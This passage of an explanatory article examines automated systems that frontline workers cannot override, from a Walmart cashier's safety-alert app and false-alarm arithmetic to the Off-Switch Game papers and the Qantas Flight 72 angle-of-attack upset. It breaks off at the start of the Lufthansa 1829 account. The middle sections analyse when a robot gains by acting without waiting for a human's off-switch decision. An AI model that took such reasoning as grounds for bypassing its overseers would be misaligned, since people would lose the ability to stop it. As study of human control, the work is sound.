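# Automated decisions that frontline workers cannot override, and how to preserve human override

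## What makes an automated decision impossible for a worker to override?

Automated systems now carry out or direct much of the work that people do away from a desk. They apply a truck's brakes, keep an airliner within fixed limits of pitch and speed, warn nurses that a patient may have a dangerous infection, and send shop workers to clean up spills. A person on the spot overrides an automated decision by cancelling, blocking or replacing it before or while it takes effect. A system is non-overridable if the worker cannot do this in time because of a technical lock, a rule that requires someone else's approval, or a practical obstacle such as punishment or lack of time. Employers and engineers build such systems partly because some accidents happen when a person overrules a machine that was right. Accidents also happen when the machine is wrong and the only person who can see the error cannot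 stop it.

A minor example comes from a Walmart cashier in southern Oregon, whom The Guardian interviewed in November 2026. She is identified only as Anna because she feared retaliation. According to IBTimes UK's account of the interview, *Walmart Cashier Says AI Safety Alerts Stopped Her From Helping*, she receives 10 to 15 safety alerts on her phone in a shift and cannot keep using the company's app until she clears the outstanding one. After dealing with an alert, she must take and upload a photograph. Once, a young woman came to her crying and in need of a pregnancy test. Anna could not get the test, presumably because she needed the app to reach it and had to clear an alert first. "I have to clear a stupid alert," she told the newspaper. She also said that the system sometimes mistakes shadows and stickers for hazards, and that it sends cashiers to problems that maintenance staff should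 handle.

Walmart told The Guardian that its AI tools are meant to improve customer service and assist employees, not replace their professional judgement. It pointed to an internal survey from June 2026 in which 84% of its US frontline employees felt confident using digital tools. The survey drew more than 1.7 million responses from about 2.1 million employees, according to UA.News' *Walmart reports growing employee confidence in AI after training*, which relays a CNBC report. But employees can feel confident using a tool whose alerts are inaccurate, such as an app that sends them across the shop to inspect a shadow.

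Anna's account is one person's, and she is not a neutral witness. She is a leader in United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers and sponsored a shareholder proposal for a report on AI's effects on Walmart's workforce, as Retail Gazette's *Walmart tries to persuade staff AI will ‘improve jobs, not replace them’* notes. Shareholders rejected the proposal in June 2026, with about 5% in favour. Anna gave no figure for how many of her alerts were false. Walmart's reply, as IBTimes UK summarises it, does not address the shadows and stickers. An earlier complaint of this general kind appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, where an entry for April 2020 alleges that a different AI system, from the firm Everseen, harmed Walmart employees.

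Walmart's general descriptions of its tools sound much milder than Anna's. In Modern Retail's *Walmart is training store-level employees to use AI* (2026), Lorraine Stomski, the company's chief talent officer, said AI will "remove friction" and help staff make better decisions. Walmart (2025) announced a workflow tool that "prioritizes and recommends tasks", at first for overnight stocking, and reported estimates from managers and team leads that it had cut shift planning from 90 minutes to 30. Nothing ties that tool to Anna's alerts, but an employee can put off a recommendation while she helps a customer, and by her account Anna could not put off the alert.

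### Operators, alarms and stops

Field operations are the work an organisation does where its service or product reaches people, such as the cockpit, the cab, the ward or the shop floor. The operator is the person doing the work where the automated decision takes effect, which here means Anna rather than Walmart. In aviation and in much legal writing, "operator" means the company that runs the service.

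A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm or intervention when the danger it is meant to detect is absent, such as an alert about a shadow. A false negative is a real danger that the system fails to detect, such as a puddle that a customer then slips on. Unless designers improve the sensors or the software, they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Anna's shadows are easy to judge, because anyone standing in the aisle can see that there is nothing on the floor. Walmart's *Retail Rewired* (2025), a promotional account of a day in the company, describes a harder situation. Troy, a technician at a store in Somerset, Kentucky, gets an alert that a refrigerated case is likely to fail, although the case shows no visible sign of trouble. If the prediction is correct, the alert is most useful while it still looks mistaken. A technician who dismissed every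 alert he could not confirm by eye would dismiss the early warnings along with the false ones. A sensible rule on overrides therefore has to consider whether the operator's view of the scene is good evidence about the problem, as it is for a shadow but not for a compressor.

Designers can slow or stop a person in two broad ways. A hard stop is a block that the operator cannot pass, or can pass only with another person's approval. A soft stop is a warning or resistance that the operator can pass alone, sometimes after giving a reason. For example, a dialogue box that asks a nurse to type why she wants an unusual dose is a soft stop, but if the pump refuses the dose whatever she types, it is a hard stop.

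Anna's app is hard to classify. She can clear an alert without anyone's permission, which makes it resemble a soft stop. But she clears it by doing what it requires, which is compliance. To override the alert, she would need a way to mark it as mistaken or postpone it, and she describes neither in IBTimes UK's account. When the hazard turns out to be a shadow, she presumably still has to walk over and photograph a clean floor. For the minutes this takes, the alert works as a hard stop, blocking everything else the app does.

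### What an override is not

People who argue about human control of machines often mean different things by it, and three of these are easily confused with an override.

Switching a system off is different from overriding one of its decisions, because it also removes every later decision, including the correct ones. For example, automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors predict a collision. A driver who presses the accelerator to cancel one mistaken stop still has the system at the next junction. If she disables it for the whole journey out of irritation, it won't brake when a child runs into the road. When a design offers only an off switch, frequent false alarms push people towards this more dangerous choice. Workers who ask for more control are not necessarily asking for an off switch. Ava Williams, a Walmart employee who spoke for United for Respect, said in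 Retail Gazette, "We are not asking Walmart to stop using technology."

Reversing a decision later is different from overriding it before it takes effect. Anna said that Walmart also uses AI in scheduling and in giving out disciplinary points for attendance. A manager can delete a point a week after the software issues it, and if nothing has happened in the meantime, the employee is more or less where she was. Many of the safeguards that unions seek provide this kind of later correction. IBTimes UK reports that union representatives want collective agreements to guarantee human involvement in disciplinary decisions, and that Stuart Appelbaum, head of the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union, warned that monitoring software may not account for an employee's personal circumstances. Later correction works when the effects of a decision can be undone, but it doesn't help a customer who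 has already left in tears or a truck that has already stopped in the fast lane.

An operator may also be able to appeal to a manager, who makes the decision instead. Whether this counts as an override depends on how far away the manager is. A supervisor at the next till who can release a lock in five seconds is also on the spot, so her action counts as an override even though the operator could not perform it. A supervisor at a regional office who answers by the end of the day offers only an appeal. Companies can call both arrangements "escalation" or "human review", so it is more useful to know whether the answer comes before the harm occurs.

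### Three ways an override can be missing

The plainest cause is a **technical lock**, where the machine either gives the operator no command to cancel the decision or ignores the command. Anna's app is a small example, and a large one is the flight protections that keep some airliners within limits whatever the pilot does with the controls. In Anna's case, the harm came less from the alert than from how the app tied a possible hazard in one part of the shop to an unrelated task in another, so that a false alarm about the floor held up a sale. If the lock had covered only the alert, she could have served the customer first and checked the floor afterwards. An outsider can find such locks fairly easily by examining the software or just trying to get past it.

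In other workplaces, workers can override an automated decision, but only with **another person's approval**. When a self-checkout machine detects a possible unscanned item, it pauses, a light comes on above the kiosk and nearby employees get a text message, according to Best Life's *Walmart Employees Slam "Really Uncomfortable" Self-Checkout Experience*, which repeats reporting by Insider. The customer is stuck until an employee steps in. The employees in that report thought the technology very effective at catching missed scans, but they disliked having to approach a stranger whom a machine had just flagged. A nurse who needs a doctor's approval to dismiss a sepsis alert, a warning of a life-threatening reaction to infection, is in the same position as the customer, with more at stake. Sometimes the machine allows the operator to override it, but her employer forbids her to do so without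 a signature.

**Practical obstacles** are the hardest to see from outside because the override exists and works. One such obstacle is punishment for using it. Some employers already score small details of a job. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes one app that times fast-food workers as they walk to and from their cars, and another that rates how warmly they greet customers. Suppose a delivery company scored driving in similar detail, and its app deducted points for hard braking even when the braking avoided a collision. Drivers could still brake, and the app would not instruct them not to, but they would know beforehand that they would lose points for it.

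Lack of time has the same effect without anyone intending it, even when a system's manual truthfully states that the driver may override it at any time. A truck at 90 kilometres an hour covers 25 metres every second. If its brakes come on for no reason and the driver needs two seconds to see that the road is clear and press the right pedal, the truck has already lost most of the speed it will lose before the override begins, and the car behind has had the same two seconds to react.

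Operators may also have no sign of what a system is doing, so they do not know there is anything to override. In November 2026, more than 300 employees of The Warehouse Group, New Zealand's largest retailer, protested at distribution centres in Auckland and Christchurch. Their union organiser, Hayley Courtney, said that AI was tracking the length of their toilet breaks. The company replied that it used scanning devices to monitor efficiency, as distribution centres have done for decades, and that this had "nothing to do with bathroom use", as NDTV's *New Zealand Workers Defecate In Shopping Aisles As AI Tracks Bathroom Breaks* reports. One side may be wrong, but workers who cannot find out what a device measures cannot contest the conclusions drawn from its data.

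Because these obstacles leave the controls intact, they may also explain how an employer and an employee can describe the same system honestly and still disagree. An executive looking at the design sees a tool that leaves decisions to staff, while an employee sees what happens to staff who make them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, is a separate difficulty that affects workers who are free to override but don't.

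### A choice older than AI

Long before shops used machine learning, engineers were arguing about whether automation should prevent every state that its designers judge dangerous, or whether the operator should be able to use any control at any time. In *Episode 34* of the safety podcast DisasterCast, the host calls this the "Question of Final Authority".

Railway interlockings prevent a signaller from setting two trains on conflicting routes, which raises the question of whether staff may bypass them to move a train out of danger. Smart infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate and have dose limits. A hospital can make these limits soft, so that clinicians may exceed them, or hard, so that nobody may. A military "battle short" is a switch that lets a crew run an engine beyond its thermal limits in combat or an emergency, when losing the engine may be better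 than stopping.

The answer differs in each of these cases for an understandable reason. The signaller often cannot see the other train. The clinician may know something about this patient that the dose table leaves out, or may have typed an extra zero. With the battle short, the limit is correct for the engine, but the crew has something more important to protect, so an override can be right even when the system has made no mistake.

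### Which cases involve machine learning

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from example data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Some of the best-known cases of blocked operators involve no machine learning. Flight protections apply fixed rules to sensor readings, and a pump compares the dose with a number in a table. A driving score that counts hard braking may need only a threshold on a phone's motion sensor. For sepsis alerts, some hospitals use fixed cut-offs for measures such as temperature and pulse, while others use statistical models fitted to the records of past patients. Automatic braking in many recent vehicles uses learned image recognition to identify what lies ahead and written rules to decide when to brake. Driverless cars depend much more heavily on learned software.

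Walmart's safety alerts probably come from a learned system. Mistaking a sticker for a hazard is a typical image recognition error, and the company has experimented with using cameras to detect hazards for years. CBS News' *At this Walmart, AI and cameras are minding the store* reported in 2019 that a test store in Levittown, New York, had thousands of cameras that could spot spills and alert staff. It is unknown whether Anna's alerts come from that experiment. Companies and workers can also disagree about whether a system is AI. The Warehouse Group said, as part of its response to its staff, that its technology is "not AI as claimed".

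The label makes little difference to the operator. A pilot who cannot raise the nose and a cashier who cannot open her app are both stuck because someone allowed the system to act on its conclusion, and a simple rule fed by a faulty sensor can produce a false positive just as an image model can. Evidence from older automation about locks, approvals and lack of time therefore applies reasonably well to newer systems, but evidence about error rates applies poorly. An engineer can trace a written rule's failure to a sensor or a threshold and reproduce it on a bench, while a learned model may fail on a pattern of light that nobody thought to test, and its accuracy in one shop or hospital may not hold in another. The older cases are also much better documented, because investigators examine air crashes publicly and at length, whereas the account of the blocked app rests on a newspaper interview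 and a company's reply.

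## When does the power to cancel an alarm do more good than harm?

An operator who can cancel automated decisions will stop some false alarms and, by mistake, some true ones. The power to cancel does more good than harm if she prevents more harm by canceling false alarms than she causes by canceling true ones. This depends partly on how many alarms are false. When the danger is rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good.

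### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Three numbers determine how far an alarm deserves belief. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases in which the danger is really present. The detection rate, s, is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe cases that set it off anyway. True alarms then make up a fraction s·p of all cases and false alarms a fraction f·(1 − p), so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is

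s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 cases, with p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 5%. The danger is present in 100 cases, and the system detects 90 of them. The other 9,900 cases are safe, but 5% of them, or 495, also produce an alarm. Of the 585 alarms, 90 are true, or about 15%. Most alarms are false, even though f is only 5%, because safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

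People can easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is 5% in this example, with the share of alarms that are false, which is 85%. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise the 5% rate even though most of the alarms people answer are false.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on where the device is used. If a company moves it to a site where one case in a thousand involves the danger, 10,000 cases yield 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are true. To make even half of the alarms true at the original site, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% without missing any more dangers.

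*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had already built sensitive warning systems with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would be followed by a collision.

### The cost condition

Whether operators should be able to cancel an alarm depends on the harm done by false alarms and by ignored emergencies, as well as on the alarm's positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real). A false fire alarm interrupts an office's work for twenty minutes, but an ignored fire can kill people, so it can be sensible to evacuate even when most alarms are false.

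Suppose that the system acts on every alarm unless the operator cancels it. She cancels a share r of the false alarms and a share w of the true ones. The override pays if

f·(1 − p)·r·(cost of a false alarm acted on) > s·p·w·(cost of a true alarm cancelled)

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the harm she causes. The harm from cancelling a true alarm is the extra harm compared with letting the system act, since the system might not have prevented all the harm.

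If r is 80% and w is 10% in the example above, the operator cancels 396 of the 495 false alarms and 9 of the 90 true ones. The power to cancel then does more good than harm if cancelling a true alarm is less than 44 times as harmful as acting on a false one.

| Cost of a cancelled true alarm | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 396 | 180 | saves 216 |
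| 44 units | 396 | 396 | breaks even |
| 100 units | 396 | 900 | loses 504 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. She correctly identifies most false alarms and nearly all true ones, but her override still does more harm than good at a cost ratio of 100.

The power to cancel does more good than harm only if r/w, which measures how well the operator tells false alarms from true ones, exceeds the cost ratio multiplied by the number of true alarms per false one. Here r/w is 8, and there are 90 true alarms for every 495 false ones. At a cost ratio of 100, r/w would have to be above 18, so an operator who cancels 80% of false alarms would have to cancel no more than about 4% of true ones.

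An operator who cannot tell real alarms from false ones cancels equal shares of both, so r/w is 1. Her override does more good than harm only if the cost ratio is below 5.5, and then the company would do even better to stop the system from acting on alarms at all. The same threshold applies to switching the system off, because that cancels every alarm. At a cost ratio of 20, switching it off saves 495 units and loses 1,800, while the selective override saves 216 overall.

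In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a similar test for choosing whether a human or a machine should detect failures. It uses the misses and false alarms of both, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Engineers can estimate some of these for a machine on a test bench. The operator's r and w are harder to obtain, and they may be worse than in the example. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes people as generally bad at judging when to override an algorithm.

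*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an alert at a cheese factory in Israel that signals when a milk container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. If the sensor has short-circuited and the container still holds milk, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. An operator who suspects a false alert can instead walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. If the alert was true, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

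Empty containers are common, unlike collisions. Each container runs out almost five times a day, while a false alert occurs about once a month across all 30 containers, so 99.975% of alerts are true. The operators estimated that remembering when they had last filled a container let them judge its state correctly 90% of the time. Over 10,000 alerts, inspecting the container whenever the operator suspected a false alert would save about two containers of milk, worth some 11,000 shekels, but would cause about 1,000 needless inspections, costing 750,000 shekels. Douer and colleagues concluded that the operator should always comply with an alert, even when he thinks it is false.

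That conclusion assumes that all his suspicions are equally reliable. An operator who connected the pipes half an hour ago has much better evidence than one with a vague memory, because a full container usually lasts four hours. Douer and colleagues gave staff a scenario of this kind. While his shift supervisor was out of the room, an operator flushed a container that the supervisor had filled about half an hour earlier. Of the staff asked, the control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all blamed the operator in the scenario for the loss, although he had followed the policy that the calculation recommends.

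### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that alarms are independent, but a failed sensor repeats its false alarm. If a sensor sticks at "danger", the false-alarm rate on that machine rises to 100% until someone repairs it. The alarm then carries no information, and the chance that the danger is real is just the base rate. An operator who has an independent 80% chance of cancelling each activation has only a 33% chance of cancelling five in a row. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software acting on a faulty sensor activated repeatedly after pilots had countered it. Repetition can also help the operator, since a driver whose truck has braked twice for nothing has good reason to distrust the third time. Once she has identified the fault, she loses nothing by switching the function off, and she no longer has to cancel each activation.

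An operator who cancels 80% of false alarms when she has a minute to look may cancel far fewer when she has two seconds. In the example with a cost ratio of 20, the override does more harm than good if r, the share of false alarms she cancels, falls below about 36% while w, the share of real alarms she cancels, stays at 10%. If haste reduces r and w in equal proportion, the override still does more good than harm, but the benefit is smaller. If haste makes her cancel indiscriminately, the result is worse, and a rise in w from 10% to 25% is enough to make the override harmful on balance, even with r still at 80%.

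The operator may also be wrong in the same cases as the system. Low sun can blind both a driver and a camera, and steam can set off a smoke detector and also look like smoke to a guard. Suppose that half of the 495 false alarms look real to the operator, so she cancels none of them, and that she cancels 80% of the rest. She then prevents 198 units of harm instead of 396, and at a cost ratio of 20 the benefit almost disappears. A trial that used only obvious false alarms would not show this reduction.

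Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, allowed for such overlap by modelling the person and the automatic monitor as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. They found that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and the person together. A hospital or factory that buys the most accurate detector and then adds a human check may therefore have to adjust the detector to suit the person's workload. Other models assume there is no overlap. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which set out the method that Douer and colleagues used in the cheese factory, assumes in its analysis of alarms that the human's and the machine's initial information is uncorrelated.

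Overriding also takes the operator away from whatever else she is doing. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this disruption as a penalty in a model of people and robots sharing control. When a handover carries the same penalty for the human and the machine, an override is worthwhile only if the human's propensity to intervene is above 0.5. This threshold rises as the human's penalty grows relative to the machine's.

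### When should a machine take authority from a person?

In the examples so far, the machine acts first and a person decides whether to stop it. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) considered the reverse case and asked when a machine should overrule a person. They used examples from driving to dispute a common principle of automation design, that "the human must have final authority over the automation".

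In Inagaki and Sheridan's first example, the vehicle ahead slows sharply. A computer checks whether the situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is failing to brake. If it finds both, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Either check can be wrong, and Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that the two kinds of error are statistically independent. They also assumed that the warning and the brakes work reliably.

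When the danger is real and the driver has not reacted, automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning works only if the driver also responds properly, so it can never prevent more of these accidents than braking. For example, if the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, automatic braking prevents 94% of these accidents (0.95 × 0.99). If only 70% of drivers respond to the warning in time, the warning prevents 66% (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70).

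When the road is clear, a warning system and an automatic braking system intervene by mistake equally often. A false warning annoys the driver and weakens her trust, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit her. Designers could make the computer wait for more evidence before deciding, but this suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

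The other example concerns a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle. Inagaki and Sheridan compared a warning with two kinds of steering intervention. Under "hard protection", a hard stop, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Under "soft protection", a soft stop, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, because the other two depend on the driver giving up the manoeuvre. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is free, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes it take more effort.

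These results are sound, but they do not show that a hard stop is best overall, because each accident-prevention formula assumes that the danger is present. To decide what to install, a designer must also weight the results by how often the danger occurs, which is rarely, and by how serious each error is. Inagaki and Sheridan described the harm from false braking in words but left it out of the formula in which braking prevents more accidents than a warning. If false braking causes enough rear-end collisions, a warning could be the better choice even though it prevents fewer of the accidents it was meant to prevent.

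Inagaki and Sheridan also reported driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki had run with two other colleagues, in which the computer made no errors. Warnings failed to prevent accidents when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that forbids what they want to do. They proposed letting the machine take authority and the driver take it back, as soft protection does, and suggested that this might also help when the machine brakes by mistake.

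### Why would a machine leave its off switch usable?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, models the same choice more abstractly. In the model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to maximise the value to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

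For example, suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Leaving the off switch usable therefore gains 3 over the best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate gives the action some chance of being good and some chance of being bad.

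The gain from waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time in the example, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 and the gain falls to 2. At an error rate of 30% the gain is zero, and above that the robot serves her better by acting without asking. This is the same as the cost condition, because blocking a bad action corresponds to cancelling a false alarm, and blocking a good one corresponds to cancelling a true alarm.

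Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which the human errs less often when more is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her choices being informed, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, switched it off equally often.

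"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show when a robot should not wait for a human's decision. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so the paper describes showing the child an off switch as irresponsible. A robot that is certain how much a human values its action should wait only for a human who never errs. Designers cannot solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful.

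In the game, waiting does no harm, but automatic brakes that waited for a driver's permission would often be too late. The game also gives the robot and the human the same goal, whereas an employer may configure a system for goals that the operator does not share. Anna, the Walmart cashier, for example, wanted to serve a distressed customer while her app required a photograph of the floor.

The human in the original game also knows everything relevant to her choice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot should sometimes act without waiting for the human, even if she is perfectly rational. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old or the new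 one. All four combinations are equally likely.

Running old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. Running new code gains 5 on the new system but loses 5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code loses at most 1.

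Garber and colleagues also proved that if one party has all the information the other has, that party can safely decide alone. A cashier looking at a shadow on the floor nearly meets this condition, as does software that detects a failing compressor no technician can see. Between a driver and a radar, usually neither does, because each has information the other lacks. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the human more information makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

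A machine that decides when to obey also needs an accurate model of the person it might disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when a human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers her preferences from those orders can do better than one that always obeys. But if the robot's model omits something she cares about, it obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended that designers make such models err on the side of obedience until they are reliable.

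## What happened when aircraft overruled their pilots on false data?

Aircraft designers have argued since the 1980s about how far pilots should be able to override an airliner's computers. Accident investigators have documented four flights, in 2008, 2014, 2018 and 2019, on which software pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled back to raise it. Each time, the software was acting on a false reading of the angle of attack. More than a hundred people were injured on one flight and none on another. The other two crashed, killing 346 people in total.

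### Angle of attack and stall

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. For example, an aircraft sinking with its nose level meets the air from below, so its angle of attack can be high even though its pitch is zero.

As the angle of attack grows, the wing produces more lift, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and lift falls rapidly. This is a stall, which is unrelated to the engines stopping. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

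Automatic stall protection lowers the nose when the measured angle of attack is too high. This may save an aircraft whose angle really is too high, but a false reading makes the protection put a healthy aircraft into a dive.

Small vanes on the outside of the fuselage turn with the airflow to measure the angle of attack. Most airliners don't display this angle, so pilots who suspect a false alarm usually cannot check the figure itself. But they can judge whether a stall is plausible from the airspeed, the horizon and the engine power.

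### Hard and soft limits

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Designers can therefore write limits into the software.

Airbus flight computers normally enforce limits on angle of attack, pitch, bank, speed and structural load that pilots cannot override. Under these rules, which Airbus calls normal law, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only the highest angle of attack the software allows. After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which drops some of the limits, or to direct law, which drops them all.

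Boeing made the limits soft on its fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can pass it. One of Inagaki and Sheridan's two kinds of steering intervention is a hard limit that blocks a lane change, and the other is a soft limit that only stiffens the wheel.

A hard limit helps a pilot who has to climb away from a mountain, because he can pull the stick fully back at once without judging how close he is to a stall. It also helps a crew that has not noticed a danger. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by France's accident investigator, the BEA, describes an Air France Airbus A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in 2012 without the pilots realising. The protection engaged, and the aircraft landed undamaged.

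A soft limit, which pilots can override, helps when they have a good reason to exceed it or when the sensor is wrong. But pilots under stress also exceed correct limits, and some have crashed by doing so. Airbus pilots can escape a hard limit only indirectly, by switching off enough equipment to make the aircraft leave normal law, the flight-control mode that enforces hard limits.

### Qantas Flight 72

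Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. In its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders, crew interviews and simulations by Airbus.

The aircraft had three identical data units, each with its own sensors, which supplied the flight computers with data such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. At 12:40 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet in smooth air, unit 1 began to send brief false values, called spikes, and marked them as valid. Its processor had probably put one quantity's label on another's value. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault.

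The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. The crew heard stall and overspeed warnings, although nothing else suggested the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast. The captain doubted the figures on his display and flew by the other instruments. The pilots had therefore recognised the warnings as false about two minutes before the false data did any harm, but they received no message that the same data could move the controls.

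For most quantities, the flight computers used the middle of the three units' values, so one wild value had no effect. They treated angle of attack differently because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong together, which would make the middle value wrong even though the left-hand sensor was correct. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2.

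Airbus had protected this average against faults. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored both current readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the error lasted longer than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight. But at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they used the next reading without comparing it with the others. Airbus's simulations showed how this gap produced the first dive:

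1. A false spike from unit 1 made the computers hold the last good average, 2.3°.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. Another spike was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the start of the first. The computers averaged its value, 50.6°, with the correct 2.3° from unit 2 and obtained about 26°, far above the 2° to 3° that is usual in cruise.
4. Stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that control pitch, 4° in the nose-down direction. A separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6°.
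5. The spike lasted about 0.4 seconds more. A limit on how fast the average could change, which normally smoothed out sudden jumps, now made the false figure fall slowly, so the two functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds.

If the false average had been above 30°, the computers would have switched to alternate law, and the dive would have been milder because stall protection would not have contributed to it.

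The captain pulled the stick back immediately, but for about two seconds it had no effect, and the aircraft fell 150 feet. The controls then responded normally, and he recovered after a total descent of 690 feet. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

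A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. The captain pulled back on his stick again, but according to the simulations it had no effect on pitch for about 2.8 seconds. The aircraft fell 400 feet.

A safeguard against a different kind of fault ended the danger from stall protection. Each flight computer had two channels that made the same calculations and compared the results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the spikes made their results differ, and the aircraft removed the affected functions from one computer after another. During the second dive, this process put the aircraft into alternate law, which has no high-angle-of-attack protection. The pilots had not caused the change, and the function that pushes the nose down at high speed was still available.

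The crew could not work out what was wrong. Caution messages scrolled past faster than they could deal with them, and they could not silence the audible warnings. They called the airline's maintenance staff in Sydney, who noticed that the messages all involved unit 1 but suggested switching off one of the flight computers, which changed nothing. A selector above the pilots' heads could cut the power to unit 1, but no procedure or message pointed them to this override. The ATSB found that the fault continued until the unit was shut down. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

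A stick that responded immediately would have shortened the dive, but it probably would not have kept unbelted passengers in their seats, because the nose dropped before anybody could react. Fixing the software was more useful. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for this data unit failure, then redesigned how the computers processed angle of attack. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, improved the unit's self-test. The ATSB named several checks that would have prevented the error or reduced its effect, such as rejecting impossible values or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch.

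Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier version of the same software, and did not detect it in reviews or simulations. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That rate was within the range that certification rules recommended for a failure of this severity.

The ATSB also judged it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, because Airbus had restricted both functions near the ground. The high-speed function was not available at approach speeds, and below 500 feet stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, longer than such a spike could last. In simulations just above 500 feet, a false command made the aircraft descend less than 100 feet, even if the pilots did nothing.

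### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when two faulty sensors disagreed with a healthy one, unlike on Qantas 72, where only one of the three was faulty. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, described the flight in its *Interim Report* (2015).

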